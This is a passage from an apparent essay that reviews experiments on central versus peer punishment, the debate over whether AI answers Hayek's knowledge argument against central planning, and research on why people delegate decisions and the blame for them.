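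Nicklisch and colleagues suggest that their result might help explain why people in large early societies accepted a ruler. On this account, people in a small society could see what their neighbours did and deal with offenders themselves, but people in a large one could not. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but can't test it. Its participants were mostly students in Bonn, where earlier experiments had found that people seldom punish cooperators. Nicklisch and colleagues expect central punishment to be more attractive in places where people punish cooperators more often.

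### An elected judge against an agreed norm

Few people would choose an authority picked at random. In *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, Fehr and Williams (2018) let players elect their authority. Members of the central group voted every round for a judge, who alone could punish and who paid an equal share of the cost. Everyone could see exactly what each member had contributed.

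Participants could also choose between two kinds of group with peer punishment. In one, as in the elected judge's group, each member privately answered a question about how much everybody should give before contributing. The computer then showed the group the average answer, which nobody had to follow. The other kind had no such question, like most earlier experiments on punishment, and almost nobody joined it.

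After the first few rounds, about 55% of players chose the elected judge and 45% chose peer punishment with a stated norm. In a separate version of the experiment, where players weren't asked to name a fair contribution, the judge's share rose to about 70% in the long run and the share for peer punishment fell to 30%. Asking the question therefore drew a sizeable minority away from the judge. The groups that could state a norm differed widely. In six of the eleven, at least two-thirds of the players settled on peer punishment, while in four others everybody chose the judge.

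Stating a norm probably helps peers more than it helps a single judge, because peers must agree on what counts as contributing too little before they can punish consistently, while a judge can be consistent alone. When players were not asked to state a norm, peer groups cooperated less and wasted more on punishment for about twelve rounds, while the judge's groups did worse for at most three. The players who chose peer punishment in the Traulsen, Zhang and Nicklisch experiments had no such way to agree on a norm, so those experiments compared central punishment with a weak form of peer punishment.

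Fehr and Williams's judge also did well under perfect information, the condition in which Nicklisch's citizens preferred to punish one another. A central enforcer can evidently appeal to people even when information is good. The election is a likely explanation, because players chose cooperative people as judges, who almost never punished contributors. But the two experiments differed in other ways, including how often players could move, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of voting.

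Evidence that groups can do without a central enforcer predates all of these experiments. In 1992 Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner published *Covenants with and without a Sword: Self-Governance is Possible*. The title is a reply to Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are only words. Nicklisch and colleagues cite the article as evidence that people can successfully enforce cooperation by punishing one another.

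Some groups may not need punishment to cooperate. In *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017) found that a simple message appealing to players' goodwill could sustain high cooperation over many rounds without it. But an appeal may not always be enough. Fehr and Williams cite an experiment in which letting players state a norm had no effect on contributions unless someone could also punish.

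### Voting for an enforcer and moving to one

People who want a central enforcer may still hope that others will pay for it. *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2013) tested whether players would accept an authority that stopped them from leaving the payment to others. Players were offered two central authorities. One fined only free-riders, and the other also fined people who had not paid the tax that supported it. The 125 participants, all biology students in Kiel, first tried both in groups of five.

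They earned more under the stricter authority, €0.86 a round against €0.63. In the earlier Traulsen experiment, fining people who did not support the police lowered earnings, but the two police forces had different costs. Each supporter in that experiment paid €0.50 however many others paid, while Hilbe and colleagues let taxpayers split most of the bill, so five of them paid €0.15 each. Whether a central enforcer is worth having depends heavily on such details, which experimenters choose.

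For the last 15 rounds, 15 of the groups chose an authority for everyone by a single majority vote, and 12 of them chose the stricter one. In the other ten groups, each player chose an authority every round and played only with those who had chosen the same one. All ten groups had already earned more under the stricter authority, yet in eight of them most players avoided it at first. Many said afterwards that they had hoped everyone would play fair. The stricter authority's share of players gradually rose from about 20% in the first five of these rounds to 55% in the last five. During this time, players in these ten groups earned only €0.64 a round, against €0.86 in the groups that voted.

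Hilbe's explanation, in the Max Planck Society's *Democracy pays*, is that people will accept rules "only if they know that these rules apply to everyone". A vote binds every player, whereas moving to a strict authority binds only the player who moves. But the vote's result also held for 15 rounds, which may have made players think further ahead. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which mattered.

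An enforcer short of money has to decide which offenders to fine first. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* reports that groups cooperated better when the punishment fund first fined people who had not supported it, then those who had not contributed to the common pot. This order kept the number of non-supporters low enough to leave money for punishing the others. When the fund had plenty of money, the order made no difference.

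### How a central enforcer wins support

In every experiment that let players move freely between central enforcement and peer punishment, a minority chose central enforcement at the start. About a third of Zhang's players began with the police. Roughly a quarter of Fehr and Williams's players began with the elected judge, and between 7% and 21% of Nicklisch's citizens began with the authority, depending on how accurate the signals were. Many of the rest started with no punishment. If people have a general taste for central control, they should have shown it before they had learned how each arrangement worked.

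With experience, participants changed their minds about central enforcement under certain conditions. The best-supported condition is that the enforcer must be able to make everyone pay for it. In the Traulsen, Zhang and Hilbe experiments, support for central punishment grew when people who did not pay faced a fine. The enforcer must also avoid punishing cooperators, which explains the difference between popular and unpopular authorities in Bonn and fits the success of the elected judges in Zurich. Poor information favours a central authority if peers respond to it by punishing too much, but when the information is bad enough, people give up on punishment altogether. Peer enforcement remains a serious alternative when peers can agree on a norm.

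A group can also acquire a central enforcer without choosing between ready-made institutions. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let players transfer their power to punish to one another. Peer punishment had failed to stop free-riding, but groups sustained cooperation once contributors who did not want to punish gave their power to members who did. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) found that groups left the punishing to their strongest member without discussion, even when that member lost money by it. Unlike Gross's players, who chose to delegate, these players may have been waiting for somebody else to act, which would produce a central enforcer without anyone having wanted one.

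### Enforcement by an automatic rule

In the Traulsen experiment, players decided whether to fund the "police", and a fixed rule then set the fines, with no human officers involved. The authorities in the Zhang and Hilbe experiments worked the same way, so all three are automated decision systems in the sense used here. Their success shows that people will sometimes support an enforcer that uses no human judgement. None of the experiments offered a human enforcer as an alternative, so they do not show that people prefer a machine to a person.

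Nicklisch and colleagues review other experiments with automatic fines. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran had players vote on whether to set up a central scheme, and its fixed cost influenced them more than whether its fines were large enough to deter free-riding. If software makes permanent enforcement cheap, groups may adopt it more readily, including schemes that don't work very well. Andreoni and Gee let groups set up a rule that punished only the lowest contributor. Since nobody wanted to be last, players soon contributed everything, and the rule rarely cost them much. But when Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl offered players an automatic scheme that would have let some members free-ride, they were unwilling to adopt it, even though standard theory predicted that they would adopt it.

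These rules used perfect records of who had contributed. An algorithm given the Bonn experiment's signals, which were 90% accurate, would receive the same false accusations as a human authority, and if it applied a rule strictly, it would punish some cooperators every few rounds. It could gain support by being restrained, as the good authorities did, or by having better information. But better information could also shift enforcement back towards peers, and Nicklisch and colleagues speculate that social networks and mobile phones could do this by making people's actions more visible to one another. That depends on who sees the data. The Bonn authorities saw only what the citizens saw, so a monitoring system that reported only to the authority would give it an advantage they lacked.

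## Whether AI removes the knowledge argument against central control

An authority that ran a whole economy would normally know much less than the people under it, and economists have argued since 1920 about whether this makes central planning unworkable. AI has revived the argument because it can take in far more information than a planning office could and learn skills that people find hard to explain.

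### Prices for things that nobody sells

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the *socialist calculation debate* with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagined a society that owned all its factories, machines and raw materials in common. People could still trade the goods they received for their own use. If one cigar traded for five cigarettes, officials who handed out tobacco would have to respect that rate. But nobody would buy or sell machines or iron ore, so these would have no prices.

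Suppose this society is considering a new railway. The line would make transport cheaper but use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. In a market economy, planners could add up the costs in money and compare them with the saving. Without prices, they would have lists of hours and tonnes but no common unit for adding them up. They could still decide to build the railway, but they would have to rely on what Mises called "vague estimates".

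Mises allowed for exceptions. The head of a household can follow production from beginning to end and judge it directly. An economy that never changed could keep using the proportions it inherited from the market, though he thought no real economy was like that.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) that planners could find prices by trial and error. Jacek Kochanowicz's 1990 introduction to Mises's essay describes the scheme. Consumers buy what they like, the state owns the enterprises, and a central board sets the price of every input. Managers must use the cheapest method of production and expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. If they order 12,000 tonnes of steel at the current price and the mills supply only 10,000, the board raises the price until orders match supply. The economist Abba Lerner argued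 along similar lines. Nearly all economists acclaimed this "Lange–Lerner solution", according to Mises Daily, which is hostile to it.

Lange's plan was only partly centralised. The board set prices, while managers decided what to order and how to produce. Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, objected in 1940 that checking the managers' calculations and preventing cheating would take a very large staff.

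### What Hayek thought a planner could not know

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that planners who had all the relevant information would face only a problem of logic, but that nobody ever has it all. He gave several reasons for this, and AI affects some of them more than others.

Some knowledge is hard to pass on. Hayek gives the examples of a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers would otherwise sail half empty, and someone who knows of a machine that is not fully used. Statistics group things that differ in place or quality, so the figures that reach the centre leave out details that a good decision may depend on. He concluded that planners would have to find a way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

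Economists often use the term *tacit knowledge* for knowledge that a person uses but cannot readily write down. What Hayek's shipper knows doesn't quite fit, because he could easily write down the ship's name and the space in its hold. His problem in 1945 was that the ship might have sailed before the note reached a ministry. Better communications solve that problem, but a skill such as calming an angry customer is harder to pass on, and only a system that can learn it from examples will help.

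A planner's capacity to process information is also limited. Hayek thought prices avoided this problem by conveying only the information people needed. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why the price rose.

Other knowledge doesn't exist until people have a reason to acquire it. A firm that makes food cans may not know how little tin it needs until the price rises and it starts to experiment. Before then, even an honest answer from the firm wouldn't give a planner this information. Hayek complained that mathematical economics left out the process by which knowledge is "constantly communicated and acquired".

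### What a faster computer solves

In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that if he were rewriting his earlier essay on the subject, he would put the equations on a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He thought the market's way of finding prices now looked old-fashioned.

Soviet planners had difficulty producing a consistent plan. In a foreword to Mises's essay, the economist Yuri Maltsev, who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, recalls his colleague Nikolai Fedorenko joking that a fully balanced plan for the following year would be ready, with the help of computers, in 30,000 years. Computers are now far faster, so the joke is poor evidence of what they could do today. But faster calculation would not have resolved the conflicts of interest that, according to Maltsev, a fierce opponent of socialism, led different levels of the planning hierarchy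 to produce contradictory plans.

Hayek's followers think the real difficulty in planning is getting the numbers to put in the equations, not solving them by computer, as Lange proposed. *The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics* (2014) argues that economists came to see planning as a matter of solving equations because their models assumed that all the information was available and unchanging. Supporters of planning sometimes leave out the difficulty of getting the numbers. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* treats planning as a computing problem and explicitly sets aside how the planners arrive at the outputs they require.

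A faster computer therefore helps a planner process the available information but doesn't supply missing information, while AI might help with both.

### A café chain with two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, model how AI could shift control towards the centre. Their example is a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, who each run a café. Each café's premises and ovens belong either to its manager or to headquarters. All three parties can put in effort that no contract could specify in advance, such as learning what a neighbourhood likes to eat. They then divide the proceeds, and each party's share depends partly on how well it could do without the others. A manager who owns her café can threaten to run it alone, so she keeps more of what her effort produces and has more reason to make that effort.

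The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds when the three join the business in random order. Of the six possible orders, a manager arrives before headquarters in three, after headquarters but before the other manager in one, and last in two. Managers can't team up without headquarters, so a manager who arrives before headquarters is effectively on her own.

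Suppose an extra hour of the manager's effort adds €12 when she and headquarters run her café together, without the other café. The *local autonomy parameter*, α, is the share of this €12 that she could produce alone, so an α of 0.2 means €2.40. The *coordination multiplier*, λ, is the factor by which the €12 grows when headquarters can direct both cafés together. When all three parties cooperate, the hour is worth the same whoever owns the cafés, so the part of her pay based on that value does not affect the comparison.

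If she owns her café, the remaining part of her reward for the hour is half of €2.40 plus a sixth of €12, which makes €3.20. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can do nothing alone and gets only a sixth of €12 × λ, or €2 × λ. Her incentive is therefore stronger under central ownership if λ is more than 1.6, which means that coordination has to make her effort at least 60% more valuable. For other values of α, the condition is

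λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés. If the managers also have more reason to make an effort when headquarters is the owner, central ownership must produce more in total. It can still produce more below the threshold, where the managers have less reason to make an effort, if the effort of headquarters matters enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's argument. Suppose each café is useless without its manager's knowledge, and she can't transfer that knowledge to anyone. When headquarters works with one manager, it gains nothing from owning the other café, so λ no longer matters. In the example, the manager's reward is €2 under central ownership and €3.20 if she owns her café. Headquarters has the same incentives either way, so local ownership is better however valuable coordination might be.

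AI changes this result if it can learn the neighbourhood's tastes from sales records. Headquarters can then own the knowledge along with the café, and the original condition applies again. Local ownership loses its automatic advantage, but central ownership is better only if coordination is worth enough. If α is 0.5, for example, the threshold is 2.5. In a simpler version with one local entrepreneur, which Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented at a workshop, the better owner of transferable knowledge depends on how much each party's effort adds, both alone and together with the other's.

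### More cafés than headquarters can follow

A headquarters may also be able to obtain more information than it can use. In the larger version of the model there are N identical cafés, and headquarters can process information about only K of them. Central ownership takes away every manager's chance of running her café alone, but only K cafés benefit from coordination. The condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

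With two cafés that headquarters can follow completely, this is the same as the earlier condition. The table keeps α at 0.2.

| Cafés (N) | Cafés headquarters can follow (K) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.04 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.20 |

The share of cafés that headquarters can follow matters much more than the size of the chain. If headquarters can follow all ten cafés in a chain instead of five, coordination needs to add only 24% to the value of a manager's effort, down from 149%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, the number of cafés headquarters can follow, by reading longer documents, searching large databases and working faster.

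The formula compares only two arrangements, in which headquarters owns either every café or none. A real chain that could follow half its cafés might buy those and leave the others to their managers. In the workshop slides, knowledge moves to the centre more gradually as K rises.

### What the model means by "efficient"

These conditions concern who should own a firm's assets to get the most out of everyone's effort. They don't show that anyone should govern a country. In the model, the three parties cooperate whoever owns the cafés, so ownership affects how hard they work but never causes headquarters to order the wrong cakes. Hayek, however, was mainly worried that a centre would make bad decisions because it doesn't know enough. The economist Avi Goldfarb, who published a reply to the model, doubts that it supports broad conclusions about Hayek and socialism, though he leaves that question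 to others in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*.

A more efficient arrangement can also leave some people worse off. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives the example of a wholesaler and a local retailer who each control essential information and split the revenue equally. With the figures scaled up into euros, each makes €3,000 after the cost of their effort. If technology then gives the wholesaler everything the retailer knows, the wholesaler can hire the retailer for the lowest wage the retailer will accept. The total gain rises from €6,000 to €8,000, and the wholesaler gets all €8,000.

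Someone in the retailer's position has good reason to withhold information or mislead whoever is collecting it. Boston's parents did something similar when they ranked schools tactically. The wholesaler could offer the retailer the full €3,000 plus part of the extra €2,000 in return for cooperating. But it may not need to, because tills and sensors can record a good deal without anyone's help.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that some decisions would stay local even with very capable AI. A rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, the law may require a human decision, and people may want a human judge. They also accept that machines perform poorly in rare cases for which there is little data, but reply that this objection conflicts with their assumption that AI can do all the cognitive work people can. That is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't show whether the AI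 a firm can buy today has enough knowledge to replace a café manager's judgement.

### Cookies, satellites and supermarkets

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig believe that economic decisions are already moving towards the centre, and their best examples come from shops. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies had a computer system at headquarters that used forecasts of customer numbers to send each shop instructions on when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987 and later introduced software that generated orders for each store. Walmart's central staff decided what every store would stock.

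In both companies, information and decision rights moved to the centre together, as the model predicts. But neither company used anything like modern AI. Mrs. Fields had an *expert system*, a program that applies rules people have written down, while Walmart had fast communications and detailed sales records. Their success shows that headquarters can take over decisions that depend on what a till can record, but it is not evidence that AI can take over decisions that depend on tacit knowledge.

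Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to the growth of large firms. The four biggest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%. This trend began too early for AI to have caused it, and some of it came too early for computers to have caused it. Brynjolfsson and Benzell cite an estimate that family-run shops' share of retail sales fell from 70% in 1948 to 39% in 1997. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite another estimate, that the share held by firms with a single shop fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. The two estimates may not count the same shops, but together they suggest that a large part of the decline came before Walmart had its satellites.

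Market share is an indirect measure of who makes decisions. A large chain can let its managers choose their own stock, while the owner of a small one may choose everything. Local shopkeepers can also lose their role without passing any knowledge to a headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Benzell give the example of Independence, Iowa, where Walmart sold $10 million of goods in its first full year, while the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. Most of Walmart's sales had evidently come from other shops, and a dozen local businesses closed over the next four years. Their owners stopped deciding what to stock because their customers went elsewhere, not because Walmart's head office took over those decisions.

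There is better evidence that earlier information technology helped large firms grow. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research in which firms that invested more in it increased their sales, though not necessarily their staff. To isolate the effect of AI on decision rights, researchers would need to follow firms before and after they adopted it and record who sets prices, hires staff and orders stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig propose this for future research.

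### Technology that informs and technology that connects

Evidence from before generative AI suggests that AI's effect on central control will depend on what firms use it for. Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, studied manufacturers in America and Europe. Plant managers and workers tended to have more autonomy where software gave them better information, and less where networks made communication within the firm easier.

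The theory behind the study explains the difference. People solve the problems they understand and pass the rest to someone more knowledgeable. Better information lets them solve more problems themselves, while better communication links make it easier to ask for help. Walmart's satellites fit this pattern because they mainly connected stores to headquarters.

AI can do both jobs, helping a shop assistant deal with an unusual complaint or summarising complaints from a thousand shops for a director. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to the same theory. They argue that AI learns from examples and so gains something like tacit knowledge, in a form that machines can copy but people can't read. If the AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people benefit most, because they can solve difficult problems without asking a human expert.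 If it can also work independently, the most knowledgeable people benefit most and total output is higher.

The model is about work and pay, so it supports only a tentative conclusion about decision rights. Staff with a good AI adviser may have less need to refer problems to managers, but the firm's directors could also use the AI's record of those problems to supervise staff more closely.

### When knowledge moves outwards

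Goldfarb uses the café chain to argue that AI could distribute decisions more widely. In a real franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, which understands marketing and supply chains, while the local manager follows a manual. An AI that had learned what headquarters knows could help the manager forecast demand, plan stock and run the café independently.

In the model, this would raise α, the share of the value that a manager can produce alone. If headquarters can follow all ten cafés and AI raises α from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold for λ rises from 1.24 to 1.98, which makes central ownership harder to justify. But AI may also increase K, the number of cafés headquarters can follow. If K rises from five to ten with the same increase in α, the threshold falls from 2.49 to 1.98. If K rises from eight to ten instead, the threshold rises from 1.56 to 1.98. The formula can therefore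 support either prediction, depending on how much AI helps managers and how much it helps headquarters.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move outwards, but they expect headquarters to keep its advantage where decisions depend heavily on one another. In their slides, they respond "maybe" to the suggestion that AI will empower local people equally, and cite evidence that a single AI agent often does better than several working together. That evidence compares ways of arranging software for a task, so it does not show that a head office with AI will outperform an independent café owner who also has it.

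Businesses may also be able to coordinate without a common owner. Goldfarb gives the examples of Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, a service for setting up online shops. Both provide small sellers with payments, logistics and analysis while leaving them to make their own business decisions. The model assumes that λ comes from central ownership. If a platform can provide some of the same benefit, the case for central ownership is weaker, although the platform's owner still controls the terms on which everyone sells.

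Goldfarb expects many people to have access to powerful AI. He notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024, and that in one experiment individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. But wide use of AI does not ensure that control is widely shared. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in an article for Khaleej Times, worries that much of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model. If every café owner followed that model's advice, each would still have the right to decide, but in practice all their decisions would come from one source. Goldfarb recognises part of this problem, and says that much depends on regulation and on competition between AI developers.

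Both sides claim support from a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that one person with AI will be able to run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see this as centralisation, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be decentralisation. Inside such a company, one person would make decisions that hundreds of employees used to share. But if thousands of these companies replaced a few giant ones, decisions across the economy would be more widely distributed than before.

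### Knowledge that exists only because people trade

Hayek's followers argue that even an AI that could learn every skill and process every record would lack some of the knowledge a planner needs, because that knowledge doesn't exist until markets create it. Acemoglu, who does not oppose regulation, agrees that Hayek's argument concerned the creation of information as much as its use. He also treats the danger of concentrated power as a separate objection that better calculation would not remove.

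Walmart buys from suppliers who compete with one another, and it can compare its results with those of other shops. This is a difficulty for writers who take Walmart as proof that a vast organisation can plan without internal markets, and therefore that a country could. Mises made a similar point in 1920, arguing that publicly owned businesses in a capitalist country could keep proper accounts and copy improvements because they were surrounded by private firms and market prices. If the whole economy became one organisation, those firms and prices would be gone.

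An AI trained on commercial records depends on markets in a similar way. Its data about the price of steel come from firms bidding against one another with their own money. If planners replaced those firms, the old data would remain useful for a while and then go out of date.

Lange's scheme partly answers the objection. Consumers would still choose what to buy, and the board would raise the price of steel when there was a shortage. With AI, the board could adjust millions of prices continuously and test changes in a few places first, producing new knowledge by experiment.

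Such a system should work best where the same decisions come up repeatedly, as they do in baking cookies and restocking shelves. These conditions are closest to the unchanging economy in which Mises thought planning was conceivable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect local decisions to have an advantage in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty. A board can learn from shortages that it has priced steel too low, but not that people would buy a product nobody has invented. An AI planner might propose new products and test some of them, perhaps more cheaply than companies do today, but it would still have to choose which ideas were worth the steel and labour. An inventor whose idea it rejected would have nobody else to ask, whereas an inventor who fails to convince one bank can try another.

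## Why giving up a decision can feel better than keeping it

People may want a central authority even when it knows less than they do. They may be unable to imagine order without someone in charge, find a strong authority comforting when they feel powerless, or want someone else to take the blame. But in experiments, people have given up money to keep control of a decision.

### Seeing a leader where there is none

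Newer theories hold that when a flock of birds turns together, each bird reacts to the ones near it, and the bird in front just happens to be there. People tend to assume that the bird in front is leading. In *Beyond the Centralized Mindset*, Mitchel Resnick uses the term *centralized mindset* for the habit of assuming that a pattern must have a leader or a plan. He studied it with about a dozen high-school students, who came to MIT to build simulations in a programming language he had designed. The language let them give simple rules to thousands of simulated creatures at once and watch what happened.

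Two students, whom Resnick calls Ari and Fadhil, simulated cars on a one-lane road. Each car slowed down if another was close ahead and otherwise sped up to the limit. A jam formed behind a police radar trap on the road, as they expected. Fadhil predicted that without the trap the cars would spread out evenly and drive at a constant speed, and other students made similar predictions. But jams still formed, because the cars started at random distances from one another. Some were so close to the car in front that they slowed down, which made the cars behind them slow down too. A student called Frank said he hadn't expected a problem "since there was nothing there".

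Frank and his partner Ramesh also tried to program ants that would gather their dead into piles. Frank suggested marking the cemetery site with a chemical. When Resnick asked who would choose the site, Frank joked that God might, and then proposed a leader ant. Ramesh thought the ants would have no reason to collect anything without a site chosen in advance.

A much simpler rule works. Resnick and a student called Callie scattered 2,000 wood chips among 1,000 simulated termites. A termite picked up a chip when it bumped into one, and put it down when it bumped into another chip. Resnick and Callie both doubted this would gather the chips into piles, because termites could also take chips away from a pile. But after 20,000 steps only 34 piles remained. A pile that disappeared by chance could never start again, so the number of piles could only fall.

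The ant project fits Resnick's account better than the traffic project does. A radar trap can cause a jam, but it doesn't direct the traffic. The students readily believed that cars would space themselves evenly with nobody in control, but they wrongly thought that a disturbance needs an outside cause. Wilensky and Resnick (1999) later described a related error as a confusion of levels, after students were puzzled to see a jam drift backwards while every car in it moved forwards. People who make this error may find group behaviour hard to predict even if they have no attachment to leaders.

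A dozen volunteers with no comparison group are also weak evidence, especially as Resnick worked beside them and suggested projects. He also cites other evidence. The psychologist David Leiser interviewed Israeli children aged 8 to 15, and nearly half assumed that the government set all prices and paid all salaries. Adults can make similar mistakes. In 1970 Evelyn Fox Keller and Lee Segel showed how slime-mould cells could gather into clusters without special cells to trigger it, but other biologists kept assuming for another decade that these cells existed. Resnick thinks experience encourages people to assume central control, since farmers do plant the rows of corn in a field, and children grow up under parents and teachers.

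But the centralized mindset is a belief about how patterns arise, and someone can hold it without wanting to be controlled. Most of Resnick's students came to enjoy programs that had no leader. When he offered to tell the termites where to put the chips, Callie said that would be "boring". The belief might still affect politics if people who can't see how a market could organise itself conclude that the government must organise it, but the simulations did not test this.

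### Feeling powerless

According to the theory of *compensatory control*, people who feel they have little control over their own lives compensate by believing that something more powerful is in control, such as God or the government. Kay and colleagues tested the theory in *God and the Government* (2008). In their best-known experiment, half the participants recalled a recent pleasant event they had controlled, and the other half recalled one they had not. Both groups recalled pleasant events, so a difference in mood was less likely to explain the result. Participants then answered questions about their belief in a God who controls events.

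In three experiments, Kay and colleagues lowered people's sense of control, and those people then believed more strongly in a controlling God or defended their political system more. In a fourth, the researchers cast doubt on whether outside sources of control were useful, and participants then exaggerated their own control. The researchers also compared 67 countries and found that lower feelings of personal control went with more support for government control. This comparison can't establish that feeling less control causes that support. A domineering government may leave people feeling powerless, and poverty could produce both the feeling and a demand for state help.

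Another team failed to replicate the experiment about God. It tested 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, following a plan it had published in advance. Recalling an event they had not controlled did not strengthen participants' belief in a controlling God in either country. Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives did believe more strongly in such a God, but the Dutch participants did not show this pattern.

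The remaining evidence is a correlation that appears in some places and an experimental finding about governments that this replication did not test. Supporters of the theory have also reported that belief in God rises when a government looks unstable, which would make sense if people substitute one for the other. But the finding about governments came from the same set of experiments as the one that failed to replicate, so it now deserves less confidence. Even if it is right, it concerns people defending the system they already live under, which for a Swiss citizen would be one that leaves many decisions to the cantons.

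### Passing on the blame

People may also hand over a decision to avoid answering for it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with students in Zurich who played in groups of four. One player, the decider, could split 20 points equally, with five for each player, or unfairly, with nine each for the decider and a second player and one each for the other two. The decider could also hand this choice to the second player, who had just as much to gain from the unfair split. Afterwards, one of the two players who stood to lose from the unfair split could give up a point to take up to seven away from the others.

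Other groups played a version in which the decider could hand the choice to a computerised die but not to the second player. The averages below are for cases that ended in the unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the decider | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The decider chose it, but could have delegated to the second player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The decider delegated and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
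| The decider chose it, but could have delegated to the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| The decider delegated and the die produced it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to the second player therefore shifted most of the punishment onto that player. Deciders who delegated also earned the most, averaging 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for those who chose the fair split and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one. When the other players could punish, 20 of 36 deciders delegated, compared with 6 of 35 when they could not. The groups were small, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. In a version with ten rounds and changing partners, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Players kept punishing mainly the delegate, even after seeing many deciders hand over the choice.

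People can blame an intermediary who had no fair option. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) describes an experiment in which some deciders handed an intermediary a choice between two unfair outcomes. These deciders lost less to punishment than those who chose an unfair outcome directly, while the intermediaries lost more than intermediaries did when the decider chose.

It is harder to shift blame to someone who only announces a decision. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decider or a spokesperson announce how money would be divided. When blame could be shifted and a spokesperson announced an unfair division, recipients punished both the decider and the spokesperson more often and more heavily. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the message.

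### When the delegate is a machine

The computerised die in Zurich was a very simple automated decision system. It took some of the blame off the decider, but less than a human delegate did. Only 39% of deciders used it, compared with the 56% who delegated to a person, but there were so few deciders that the difference could be due to chance.

The die produced an unfair result 40% of the time, the same as the share of human delegates who chose the unfair split. But participants knew the die's odds and had to guess what a person would do. Players who wanted to punish someone also couldn't take points from a die, so the decider was the obvious target. Bartling and Fischbacher interpret the punishments as a measure of responsibility, and on their account chance can't be responsible for anything.

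Oexl found that intermediaries who chose between the outcomes received extra punishment, while those who could only start a random draw did not. By analogy, a clerk who starts an allocation program might not take much blame away from the official who adopted it.

A die is a poor stand-in for a modern AI system, however. People may see software that seems to weigh each case as more like the second player than a die. They could also blame the company that built it, which had no equivalent in the game. Everyone in the game knew that the decider had chosen to use the die and what the alternatives were, but a family refused a school place may not know who chose the software or set its priorities. An official who says that the computer decided may then escape more blame than the deciders in Zurich did.

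### Reluctance to decide for other people

People may avoid a decision because it affects others, not only because they fear punishment. In *Computational and neurobiological foundations of leadership decisions* (2018), Edelson, Polania and colleagues let group leaders make decisions themselves or leave them to the group. Some decisions affected only the leader, and others affected the whole group. Leaders were less willing to decide when the group's welfare was at stake. Edelson and colleagues call this *responsibility aversion*. According to the University of Zurich's *Lead or Follow*, attitudes to risk, losses and being in control did not explain why some people were more averse than others. People wanted to be more certain of the best choice before deciding for others, and the extra certainty they wanted was greatest in those most averse to responsibility.

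Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026) measured that certainty directly in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*. They showed participants two circles and asked which contained more dots. Sometimes a correct answer earned money only for the participant, and sometimes for each of the four people in the group. Participants were just as accurate when they answered for the group, but less confident. The confidence gap persisted among 108 people who learned after every answer whether they had been right. In a version with no group, quadrupling the participant's own stake did not reduce confidence, so the larger total payout was probably not the cause.

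In another version, participants could pass the question to a panel of experts. If the panel was right 90% of the time, participants delegated more often when answering for the group than when answering for themselves. If it was right 70% of the time, there was no difference. The panel's accuracy had a much larger effect on delegation than responsibility did. Most participants leaned towards answering the question themselves, even when their own confidence implied that the experts would do better.

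These results do not show a preference for a central decider as such. The leaders studied by Edelson and colleagues gave up their decisions to a group vote, which spread the right to decide among more people. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* similarly reports that participants who could play alone or join a majority vote were more likely to join after bad experiences. Someone who wants to avoid responsibility may be happy with a ruler, a committee or a referendum, whichever is available.

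### Paying to keep a decision

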